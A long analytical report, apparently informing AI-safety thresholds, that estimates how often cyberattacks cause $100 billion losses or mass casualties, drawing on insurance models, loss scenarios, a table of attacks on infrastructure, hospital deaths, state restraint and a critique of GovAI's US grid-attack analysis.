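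The second step is the weakest, because nobody has observed enough catastrophes to measure their probabilities. Three vendors supply most of the models, and Currat and colleagues warn that different models can give different results for the same portfolio. In 2022 the Bank of England tested insurers against a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a systemic ransomware attack. It then urged the industry to agree on how likely such events were.

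In 2023, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared models and put the industry's 1-in-200-year loss at roughly $16 billion to $33 billion. If insurers bore 10% to 20% of the total, as Pal and colleagues expected for CrowdStrike, the economic loss would be about $80 billion to $330 billion. That is consistent with the estimate from past attacks of one $100 billion event every one or two centuries. The agreement adds only a little confidence, because the models also include accidents, the insured share could be quite different in another event, and both estimates rest on assumptions about losses that nobody has seen.

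The prices of catastrophe bonds put a loose upper limit on how often investors, who have money at stake, expect large cyber losses. A buyer earns interest but loses some or all of the money invested if the insurer's catastrophe losses pass an agreed level. The first publicly placed cyber bonds, in late 2023, paid margins of roughly 9% to 13% a year. A 13% margin would just compensate for losing everything about once in eight years, and a 9% margin about once in 11. Investors also want a profit, so they must have expected such losses less often than that. The limit applies to one insurer's claims, not to a $100 billion attack. Investors bought more than $1.3 billion of cyber bonds in 2025.

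Ordinary premiums are a poorer guide to risk, because competition and plentiful capital can push them down even when risk is growing. By early 2026, American cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, although the number of claims rose by 20% in 2025.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language, recently showed how hard it is to estimate expected loss from shared exposure. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known, and the flaws could let an outsider take control of a server without logging in. CyberCube linked PHP to more than 600 other technologies. Howard (2026) explains in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* that some customers cannot repair the products that contain PHP and may not know it is there.

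PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. *NSA warns of critical website flaw* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Wikipedia and European government websites went offline that day. Amazon detected attempted attacks four days before the fixes, and attempts later numbered in the millions, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026). But CyberCube knew of no confirmed break-ins as of 23 October, and insurers had not received many claims by 4 November.

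Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the insurer Coalition, gave two reasons. The vulnerable servers run many versions of PHP in many configurations, so an attack built for one often fails on another. Claims also lag behind break-ins, because an intruder may wait weeks before stealing data or demanding a ransom. Coalition sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to say the danger has not passed, but others also saw grounds for caution. Only about a third of identifiable PHP installations run versions that the fixes cover. The median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws in its systems that attackers are known to be using. Security researchers also built working attacks faster than Henriques's timetable suggests. In one case, AI did in a week what had once taken a top team months.

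CyberCube expects losses to emerge slowly rather than in a single catastrophe. It is too early to put a cost on the episode, but the first two weeks suggest that losses should not be estimated by multiplying the number of a product's users by a typical loss. A flaw in software that runs 70% of websites does not disable 70% of websites, because the damage depends on how many of them one attack can reach before their owners respond. Variety among the machines can greatly reduce that number.

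### Three sets of disaster scenarios

Published scenarios for extreme attacks differ far more than the catastrophe models do. In 2015, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies described a scenario in which an attack damages generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. Some areas recover within a day, while others take weeks. Lloyd's judged the event improbable but within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers should be able to survive.

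In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts business worldwide. Its headline loss of $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

Also in 2023, Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco ran six scenarios from earlier studies through a single model of the American economy. Eling summarises the results, which are much lower, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*.

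| Scenario | Estimated loss | Area | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, attack on payments | $3.5 trillion | World | Five years |
| Lloyd's, blackout | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion | United States | Five years |
| Eling, hospitals | $6.2–62.1 billion | United States | Until recovery |
| Eling, IT failure across several sectors | $24.2–47.1 billion | United States | Until recovery |
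| Eling, extortion through industrial controls | $11.6–34.8 billion | United States | Until recovery |
| Eling, city services | $23.3 billion | United States | Until recovery |
| Eling, telecommunications | $1.5 billion | United States | Until recovery |
| Eling, cloud provider | $0.54–1.26 billion | United States | Until recovery |

The losses in both Lloyd's scenarios exceed $200 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's definition. None of Eling's six scenarios reaches $100 billion, but four exceed $10 billion.

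### How the inoperability model works

Eling and his co-authors used a dynamic inoperability input-output model, which economists developed to study natural disasters. Inoperability is the share of a sector's normal output that it is failing to produce. In its standard form, the model updates this share each day:

*q(t + 1) = q(t) + K × [A × q(t) + c(t) − q(t)]*

Here *q* lists the inoperability of every sector, *A* describes how strongly a loss in one sector reduces output in the others, *c* is any fall in customers' demand, and *K* sets how quickly each sector adjusts and recovers. The total loss is each sector's inoperability times its normal daily output, summed over all sectors and days.

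If an attack stops 40% of output in a hypothetical sector that normally produces $1 billion a day, the loss on the first day is $400 million. If the sector then regains a fifth of its missing output each day, the daily loss falls to $320 million, then $256 million, and so on, for a total of $2 billion. A second sector of the same size that loses 1% of its output for every 10% the first one loses would add $200 million.

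The speed of recovery has the greatest effect. If the first sector regains only a fiftieth of its missing output each day, instead of a fifth, it loses $20 billion instead of $2 billion. Eling attributes the tenfold range in the estimate for hospitals to uncertainty about how much of the sector would stop and how soon it would recover. The shape of the recovery matters as well. If the 40% stayed offline for two weeks and then came back at once, the loss would be $5.6 billion, compared with $2 billion if the sector regained a fifth of its missing output each day and was almost back to normal after the same two weeks.

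Using one method for all six scenarios makes them comparable, which earlier studies were not. But the equation is linear, so doubling the initial shock always doubles the loss. It doesn't capture thresholds, such as the point at which a bank run starts or a hospital becomes too overwhelmed to function. It also measures lost output and leaves out repairs and lawsuits, which can be much of the cost of an attack.

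The results at the low end look too small. In the cloud provider scenario, the United States loses at most $1.26 billion, which is less than even the lower of the two main estimates for the CrowdStrike failure, $1.7 billion. CrowdStrike's update was a mistake that the company quickly withdrew, so a prolonged failure of a major cloud provider could plausibly cost more.

### Why the totals are so far apart

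Lloyd's figure for the attack on payments is about 56 times Eling's largest loss, but much of that gap arises because Lloyd's counts worldwide losses over five years, while Eling's $62 billion is a loss to the United States in one year. The world economy is about five times the size of the US economy used to calculate Eling's loss as 0.3% of annual output, so the two differences together account for a factor of about 25. As a share of the economy in question, Lloyd's loss averages about 0.7% a year for five years, a little over twice Eling's 0.3% in a single year.

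However, counting losses over five years can change how much harm a study finds. If factories make up their missed production within months, adding later years changes little. If companies fail, investment falls or people lose trust in electronic payments, output may stay lower for years, and a study that covers only the time until the computers work again will miss most of the harm. Most past attacks resemble the first case. NotPetya, for example, delayed sales at Beiersdorf. There is little evidence about the second case because no attack has yet disabled a payments system on which much of the world depends.

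The length of the initial disruption explains more of the difference between the blackout and Eling's smaller scenarios. Telecommunications recover in about a week in Eling's scenario, while parts of the blackout last for weeks and stop almost every business in the affected area. Replacing damaged generators also takes longer than restoring data.

These scenarios are better evidence about severity than about frequency. Lloyd's gave its blackout scenario a broad return period, but based it on judgement rather than a rate calculated from past events. A developer could use Eling's results to argue that a disruption lasting a few weeks is unlikely to cause $100 billion in losses, or Lloyd's to argue that an attack on power or payments could cause much larger losses, but neither would show how much a new model changes the odds.

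### Whether insurers could carry the loss

Eling concludes that extreme cyber losses are generally insurable. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage and the 2011 tsunami in Japan about $210 billion, and the insurance industry survived paying its share of both. But in a report with the London School of Economics, the reinsurer Swiss Re argues that an extreme accumulation of cyber losses "by definition" exceeds what private companies can bear, and calls for a mix of public money, insurance and capital-market investors, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*.

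The disagreement is mainly about which losses count as extreme. If insurers bore 10% to 20% of Eling's $62 billion, they would pay about $6 billion to $12 billion, less than one year's cyber premiums. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, insurers bore about 7% to 9% of the total. If they bore 7% of the $3.5 trillion payments scenario, they would pay $245 billion, or about 15 years of premiums. Swiss Re is right about losses of that size, but its phrase "by definition" doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as extreme.

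Whether pooling helps insurers also depends on how heavy the tail of losses is. Pal and colleagues describe earlier proofs that pooling independent risks reduces the capital needed for a bad year if the average loss is finite, but not if it is infinite. For Pareto losses, the combined loss from ten equal, independent risks in a very bad year is about 10^(1/α) times the loss from one, where α is the tail index. With an index of 1.5, the ten risks together need about five times the capital of one. With an index of 0.7, they need about 27 times as much, compared with ten times if held separately, so ten insurers would be safer keeping one risk each than sharing all ten.

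Insurers can sell cyber cover partly because a limit on each policy makes their average loss finite. The limit doesn't cap the damage an attack causes, and the victims, their customers or the state bear any losses above it.

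## How often attacks have caused physical damage, and what states have held back from

Cyber insurance policies commonly exclude attacks on power, water or machinery, so insurance records contain little about them. These attacks still matter for setting a threshold, because they are probably the most direct way for hackers to kill people and one of the largest published loss scenarios centres on a blackout. They are rare enough to examine one by one.

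### The best-documented cases

The table lists attacks that damaged equipment or cut off an essential service. It leaves out attacks on hospitals, where the main question is whether patients died.

| Case | Effect | Duration | People or systems affected | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges damaged | Months | One nuclear site | United States and Israel, in press reports; neither has confirmed it |
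| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Power cut in three regions | 1–6 hours | About 225,000 customers | Russian military intelligence |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Power cut in Kyiv | About an hour | About a fifth of the city's demand | Russian military intelligence |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Petrochemical plant shut down | Two shutdowns | One plant | Russian state research institute, according to the US government |
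| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Fuel pipeline closed | About five days | About 45% of the East Coast's fuel | Criminals |
| Viasat, Europe, February 2022 | Satellite internet cut off | Hours to weeks | Tens of thousands of modems | Russia, according to the US, UK and EU |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 | Mobile phone network down | Days | About 24 million customers | Russian military intelligence, according to Ukraine |
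| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | Heating lost in freezing weather | About two days | More than 600 apartment buildings | No formal attribution |
| Caracas, Venezuela, January 2026 | Power cut | No official figure | Parts of the city | United States, in press reports |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Small generator shut down | Four days | No loss of supply | Iran-linked hackers, in press reports |
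| US water systems, July 2026 | Loss of control, some flooding and low pressure | Mostly hours | More than 100 systems targeted | Iran suspected |

Only Stuxnet wrecked industrial machinery in large numbers. Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that hackers had badly damaged a blast furnace at a steelworks, but it never named the plant, so outsiders could not verify the report. In most other cases, the attackers switched something off or locked the operators out, and staff restored the service within hours or days, often by hand. This fits Johansmeyer's argument that people can reverse cyber damage more easily than storm damage.

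The Triton malware interfered with the equipment that shuts a plant down safely when something goes wrong. The attackers triggered that equipment, apparently by mistake, and the plant stopped. If they had kept it from working during a real emergency, it could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

Ten of these cases happened in the 12 years from 2015 to 2026, a little under one a year. The true rate is higher because small incidents often stay private. None of the ten is among the billion-dollar attacks counted earlier.

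### The attacks of 2026

Three of the ten cases happened in 2026, and all three have at least a suspected link to a military conflict. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) reported an American cyberattack that cut power in Venezuela on 3 January, the day US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro.

On 26 and 27 July, five months into the war between the United States and Iran, hackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) describes the worst effects. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant, leaving only the water in the city's tower. The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communications with its equipment, but crews kept the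 water running.

Utilities in at least 12 states reported attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One in Georgia told customers to boil their water until tests showed it was safe, and two in New Jersey switched to manual operation without interrupting supply. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July but found no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), so the number of targets is a poor measure of the harm.

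Nobody has firmly established who was responsible for the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A group calling itself APT Iran claimed credit, and Minnesota officials were unsure whether a single group had carried out all the attacks. President Trump rejected the Iranian link and blamed Minnesota's incompetence, according to Schneier on Security's *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026).

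The British case is similar. The government confirmed an incident at a small generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times (2026). It had not formally attributed the attack when The Next Web published *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. A government source quoted by The Jerusalem Post called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far too small to be legally required to report cyberattacks. The public might never have heard of the attack without a newspaper investigation.

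Later reports suggest that attackers are becoming more ambitious. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Week of outages, plus real attacks on refrigeration controllers* (2026), an AI-written news summary, mentions an October attack that changed refrigeration settings at about 700 French supermarkets. The table omits this case because the evidence is thin. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) describes a better-documented campaign against American and British utilities. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that CyberAv3ngers, a group that officials link to Iran, had moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging computers used for safety. Triton was so dangerous because it attacked safety equipment, but the new campaign has no reported casualties.

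### Deaths linked to attacks on hospitals

None of the attacks in the table has a confirmed death toll. The strongest evidence that cyberattacks kill people comes from hospitals, where ransomware can delay treatment by locking staff out of records, test results and equipment.

In September 2020, an attack on a university hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance to take a 78-year-old woman to another city. The diversion delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. German prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry but could not show that the delay had caused her death, because she was already so ill. In Alabama, a mother sued a hospital over the death of her baby, who was born during a 2019 attack. She alleged that staff had missed signs of distress because they could not see the usual monitors, but the hospital disputed her claim.

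A death in London is more firmly linked to a cyberattack. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several of the city's hospitals. An investigation by King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a test result, caused by the attack, was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

Researchers can use statistics to detect deaths that no investigation could trace to an attack. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks with hospitals that were not attacked. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began, because these patients could not have chosen to go elsewhere. They estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. This estimate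 relies on the assumption that death rates would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups of hospitals, and it leaves out most younger patients.

That total is close to the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law, but it comes from many attacks over six years, and the law's threshold applies to a single incident. No cyberattack is known to have killed 50 people. If none did between 1998 and 2025, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of about one every nine years. This limit is less certain for deaths than for financial losses, because an attack on a supplier to hundreds of hospitals could cause dozens of deaths that can't be clearly linked to it.

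### How much of the record involves states

States carry out far more cyber operations than the table lists, but most are espionage or minor disruption. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), an academic database, recorded about 2,500 politically motivated operations between 2000 and 2023. The table has six cases from those years with an apparent state sponsor, or about one for every 400 operations. Activists carried out some of these operations, but even if states were behind only half of the 2,500, the share would be about one in 200.

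States play a larger part in the financial losses. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of state-linked catastrophes at $40 billion over 26 years. That matches the sum of three events in his catalogue: Yaha at $21.7 billion, NotPetya at $13 billion and WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blame on North Korea, at $5.2 billion. The three make up 11% of the catalogue's losses.

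The state-linked total and its share of all losses both depend on doubtful cost estimates from before 2005. The Yaha worm accounts for more than half of the $40 billion total, but its estimate comes from a single source. The worm grew out of hostility between India and Pakistan, which does not prove that a government ordered it. If every estimate from before 2005 is ten times too high, the state-linked total falls to about $20 billion, but its share doubles to about 22%.

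States' share is much larger for recent attacks. North Korean hackers robbed Bybit, and the United States has charged four members of China's military over the Equifax breach. Together with NotPetya and WannaCry, these make up four of the eight billion-dollar attacks since 2009 and more than three-quarters of the eight attacks' combined cost. NotPetya alone accounts for almost half of that combined cost, so one more large attack could change states' share a lot. Even so, a model of the most costly attacks that includes only criminals would leave out most of the recent losses.

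These four operations were mainly thefts or attacks on data, not machinery. States have used hackers to cause billions of dollars in damage, but rarely to destroy equipment or black out cities.

### Why there have been so few

Scholars have offered several explanations, and they lead to different expectations about a major war.

One explanation for states' restraint is that such attacks are not very useful. Thomas Rid argued in 2012 that cyber war would not take place, because war, as the military theorist Clausewitz defined it, is violent, serves as a means to an end and has a political purpose. No cyberattack had met all three conditions. His argument is about what counts as war, so it gives little reason to think sabotage can't be costly. NotPetya cost billions of dollars without meeting his definition. Erik Gartzke argued that the effects of a cyberattack usually fade, so an attacker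 gains little unless it can exploit the disruption with military force. A country willing to use that force could often achieve the same result with bombs.

Lennart Maschmeyer puts more weight on operational difficulty. In his account, hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. A precise and damaging attack requires long preparation inside the target's systems, while a fast and damaging one may spread out of control. The hackers who caused a brief blackout in Ukraine in 2015 spent many months preparing. NotPetya did much more damage, but it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

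Fear of retaliation is a third possible reason for this restraint. A state that blacks out a rival's cities risks an attack on its own grid or a military response. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which state-backed attackers want to cut power to about a million customers on the US grid and cause billions of dollars in losses, while staying below the level that would make retaliation certain. According to *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion column in the Washington Free Beacon, leaked reports of American access to Russia's grid helped deter Moscow. This is hard to verify because Russia might have held back anyway.

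States may also be saving their access for a war. In 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies found little there worth spying on and concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis. The United States has reportedly made similar plans, including Nitro Zeus, which would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its grid if nuclear diplomacy had failed. Little is public about how ready that plan was, and officials had a reason to make it sound formidable.

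Such a stockpile does not last indefinitely. Johansmeyer cites Max Smeets's argument that cyberweapons are short-lived because defenders eventually fix the flaws they depend on. Volt Typhoon's five years of access show that a state can keep its access for longer than any one flaw lasts, but it has to keep renewing that access.

| Explanation | What it predicts in a major war |
|---|---|
| Limited usefulness | Few serious attacks, with bombs and missiles doing most of the damage |
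| Operational difficulty | Many attempts, most of which fail or cause short outages |
| Fear of retaliation | A sharp rise between the countries at war, but continued restraint towards others |
| Access held in reserve | A burst near the start, then fewer attacks as defenders find the intruders |

### What recent wars suggest

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has provided the longest test of cyberattacks in wartime. The attack on Viasat came about an hour before the invasion, which fits the idea that states hold access in reserve. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped hackers from cutting power to an area with about two million people, and in October that year hackers caused an outage during a wave of missile strikes. But missiles and drones have caused nearly all of the wartime blackouts. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026)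 reports that hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda in December 2026, when residents were enduring long power cuts from Russian strikes.

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain this. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian power stations, so it had little reason to think that hacking them would provoke a worse response. A better explanation is that such cyberattacks are hard to carry out and of limited use. Ukraine also had years of practice and extensive foreign help in defending against them, so Russian cyberattacks might be more effective against a less prepared country.

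Attacks on American water and energy systems increased after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, as the retaliation theory predicts when a country has less left to lose. Their small effects suggest that the hackers' abilities still limited the damage. The operation in Caracas fits Gartzke's view, because the power cut accompanied a military raid. It also fits the retaliation theory, because Venezuela had little ability to respond in kind.

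We can't tell from these conflicts what would happen in a war between China and the United States. Both have far more capable hackers than Iran, and each has reason to prepare attacks that it would not use in peacetime. Past losses also provide almost no information about how likely such a war is, or how likely it is to include a $100 billion cyberattack. As an illustration, if the war had a 1% chance of starting each year and a 20% chance of including such an attack, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of one. If those chances were 3% and 50%, it would add 1.5 points, which is more than the 0.5% to 1% annual risk suggested by past losses.

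State restraint also makes the catalogue weaker evidence that devastating attacks are unlikely. Johansmeyer thinks that worst-case fears have made states cautious, and that the catalogue gives little reason to expect truly devastating events. But if states have avoided the attacks they considered most dangerous, the catalogue mainly covers attacks whose effects they expected to be tolerable. NotPetya shows that states can misjudge those effects, but not how much harm a deliberate attempt at maximum damage would do.

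How AI might change the risk depends on why states have held back. If the main obstacle is difficulty, a model that makes attacks easier would weaken it. If states mainly fear retaliation, the greater danger is that the ability spreads to people who do not share that fear. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorist groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure for this reason.

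### GovAI's analysis of a $100 billion attack on the US grid

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works backwards from a level of damage to what an attacker would need to cause it. It estimates that $100 billion in losses would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, slightly more people than in the Lloyd's blackout scenario. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

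The blackout of August 2003, an accident that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, offers a rough check on the cost. GovAI's figures imply

*100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours*

or about $6 of damage per person-hour. An official investigation put the American cost of the 2003 blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion. If people were without power for a day on average, that comes to about $3 to $8 per person-hour, or $6 to $15 in 2025 dollars. GovAI's figure is at the low end, so a blackout somewhat smaller or shorter than the one it describes might also cost $100 billion.

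GovAI also describes its scenario as "four orders of magnitude" (roughly 10,000 times) more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. Ukraine's 2015 blackout is the natural comparison. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that it left more than 200,000 people without power for several hours. The more exact figure is 225,000 customer accounts, many of which serve a whole household, and the outages lasted one to six hours.

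| Assumption about Ukraine in 2015 | Person-hours | GovAI's scenario is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 225,000 people, 1 hour | 225,000 | 75,000 |
| 225,000 people, 3 hours | 675,000 | 25,000 |
| 225,000 people, 6 hours | 1.35 million | 12,000 |
| 2.5 people per account, 6 hours | 3.4 million | 5,000 |

The claim is about right under three of these four assumptions. If every outage lasted only an hour, the gap would be closer to five orders of magnitude, and GovAI's figure would understate it. Much of the gap comes from duration. Counting each account as one person, GovAI's blackout affects about 440 times as many people as the 2015 blackout, and it lasts 28 to 168 times as long. An attacker who cut power to a hundred million people for only three hours would still cause far less than $100 billion in damage.

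A much larger blackout affected about 70 million people in Turkey for several hours in 2015. European grid operators investigated and blamed overloaded power lines, so GovAI is right to leave it out, though some have accused Iran of causing it. If it had been a cyberattack and had lasted eight hours, GovAI's scenario would be only 30 times as large.

The attack on Kyivstar should be counted, though not as a grid attack. If 24 million customers lost phone service for just one day, they lost 576 million person-hours of service, also about a thirtieth of GovAI's scenario. Losing phone service does much less harm than losing electricity, and one company's network is easier to disable than a national grid. But hackers have already cut off an essential service for tens of millions of people, so the number of people in GovAI's scenario is closer to precedent than "four orders of magnitude" suggests.

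GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. The first is to physically damage critical equipment. Large transformers and generators are often custom-built and can take months to replace. However, protective systems are meant to disconnect this equipment before it breaks. In a 2007 test, US government researchers destroyed a generator by remote command, but only after switching off its protection. A real attacker would have to overcome such protection at many sites.

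The other route is to start a cascading blackout and then stop operators from restoring power. In a cascading blackout, one failure overloads other parts of the grid and causes them to disconnect too. Starting the cascade may require less lasting damage, but grid companies train for restoration and can often bring much of the system back within a day or two. The attackers would have to keep disrupting restoration for a week while engineers looked for them and switched to manual control.

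GovAI finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in either route. The main constraint is the organisational capacity to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Attackers would need to understand different companies' equipment, stay hidden at every target and act at the right time. If each of 50 hidden intrusions had an independent 5% chance of discovery before the attack, the chance that all 50 stayed hidden would be about 8%. One discovery could prompt a search for the others, though it would not necessarily expose them.

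The number of separate problems could be smaller. Jon Wellinghoff, a former US energy regulator, has claimed that losing just nine substations could black out the whole country for more than 18 months, but this does not show that hackers could disable those substations for long enough. Utilities also share suppliers and designs. In the summer's attacks on water systems, the FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups, provided by outside companies. Such similarities could let attackers repeat a successful method. Water utilities are usually smaller and less well protected than the operators of the main power grid, so the same approach might work less well against the grid.

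GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards because such an attack depends so heavily on coordination. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers manage that coordination would probably create more serious dangers in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so AI would change less for them, and fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside a war. GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion in harm would be much easier and may be a more useful threshold.

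This reasoning is persuasive for criminals and small groups, but less so for states. GovAI calls the effect of helping top-tier states "unclear". If attacks became easier to prepare, that could matter even if states' intentions stayed the same. A state that can maintain access to 20 utilities today might maintain access to 200, and would then enter a war with far more options. Analysts could not detect this change by counting peacetime attacks.

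## Why the past record may mislead

The estimates so far assume that past attacks are a fair sample of what could have happened, and that conditions will stay similar. Both assumptions need correcting. Near misses, and losses that no one has put a price on, suggest that the risk has been higher than the record implies. Since 2004, better defences have made some kinds of attack rarer, while growing dependence on software has made successful attacks more expensive. AI could raise or lower the rate of attacks, and losses from before 2026 are of little help in predicting which.

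### How much worse the 2017 worms could have been

WannaCry spread freely for only about seven hours because a security researcher triggered its kill switch. The malware checked whether a certain gibberish web address was live, and stopped encrypting files if it was. The researcher registered the address for a small fee, which prevented most of the further damage. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, so the harm elsewhere was a side effect. Microsoft had published fixes for the flaws behind both worms before the attacks, so many computers were already protected.

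Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of these worms could have caused about $100 billion of damage in 2017. They compare four calculations:

| Starting point | How it becomes a worldwide figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's speed | Infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours for 2 to 13 more hours, and damage rises in proportion | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya's cost to Ukraine, 0.5% of GDP | The whole world loses the same share | $408 billion |
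| Share of Ukraine's computers that NotPetya destroyed, 5% | Owners replace 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Three Lloyd's scenarios from 2019 | A worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers | $85–193 billion |

The result based on WannaCry's speed depends on how long infections keep doubling. Eight more hours of doubling gives 24 million infections and $210 billion in damage, and ten gives 78 million and $674 billion. But the worm would have slowed down as it ran out of vulnerable machines and people disconnected theirs. Damage would also have grown more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work. Halstead and Righetti therefore discount the highest results.

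The cost per machine is uncertain too. This calculation assumes about $8,700, while the Lloyd's scenarios imply about $2,700. The security company Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch directly prevented 14 to 16 million infections, including repeat infections of the same machine. Fifteen million infections would cost about $130 billion at the higher figure and about $40 billion at the lower one.

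The two calculations based on Ukrainian figures are weaker. One uses the finance minister's figure of 0.5% of GDP, which is doubtful. The other counts the cost of new computers but leaves out lost business, and its published result appears to be a mistake, since 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

That leaves the Lloyd's scenarios as the main support for $100 billion. Lloyd's did not fully explain how it estimated business interruption. Its hypothetical worm also enters each company through an email attachment that someone has to open, whereas WannaCry needed no help from users and might have reached more machines. So $100 billion is a plausible worst case, but tens of billions is equally defensible. The same worms would do less harm now. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect the burst of network traffic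 that a worm produces. Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today.

Counting near misses can change the base rate considerably. If each of the two worms had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected number of such events since 2009 would be 0.2, or one every 85 years. That is twice the rate from the tail estimate with an index of 1. With a 5% chance, the two methods would give the same rate, and with a 25% chance, the rate would be one event every 34 years.

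Nobody knows the right percentage, and there are reasons to keep it low. WannaCry's kill switch looks like a mistake that another attacker might not repeat, but NotPetya's focus on Ukraine was a choice, and a state with similar aims would probably make the same one. Bad luck also made the record worse than it might have been. Both worms used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Without that leak, there might have been no billion-dollar worm since 2009.

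### Better defences and greater dependence

Early damage estimates are too unreliable to show how far losses fell after 2004, but the number of large worms clearly dropped. Halstead and Righetti list 17 large worms from an earlier version of Johansmeyer's catalogue. Thirteen were released between 1999 and 2004, two in 2007–2008, and two in 2017.

Halstead and Righetti's main explanation is that worms became harder to write. In 2003 Microsoft introduced an email filter that blocked the early worms' usual route, and a year later it was catching more than 90% of spam. Microsoft also began releasing security fixes on a regular schedule in 2003. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. One study they cite found that the average effort behind a piece of malware grew from about one person-month in 2000 to ten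 in 2018. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks, while they think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a person-year of work at a state level of skill.

Attackers' incentives may also have changed. Police caught several worm writers, and criminals can usually make more money from chosen victims than from a worm they can't control. If difficulty was the main obstacle, an AI model that writes exploits would remove it, but the effect would be smaller if most attackers now have little reason to release worms. The early record suggests that at least some people would use such a model to make them, because about a quarter of the 17 worms may have been attempts at widespread destruction, and others seem to have been demonstrations of skill.

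Growing dependence on software has the opposite effect, making attacks more harmful. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover was expensive mostly because the factories could not run without their computers. The disruption caused by a 2001 worm would now stop far more production, payments and medical care, so adjusting its cost for inflation does not show what it would cost today. The market for exploits may reflect both changes. One broker's highest advertised price rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. Halstead and Righetti attribute this partly to better-protected software and partly to attackers now being able to extract more value.

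The years since 2009 are therefore a better guide to frequency than earlier years, but even they may understate the damage a successful attack would do today.

### Losses that nobody has priced

Victims do not report every attack. In the yearly survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute, a fifth of the organisations admitted that they did not report some intrusions to the police because reporting cost too much.

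Few companies could hide a billion-dollar loss, so the record probably omits more harm to others than to the direct victims. NotPetya cost the victims' customers about four times as much as it cost the victims. At that ratio, an attack with $200 million in direct losses would cost $1 billion in total, but a catalogue of billion-dollar attacks that relied on the victim's accounts would leave it out. The ratio was probably unusually high because NotPetya hit a shipping line and a delivery company that many other businesses depended on.

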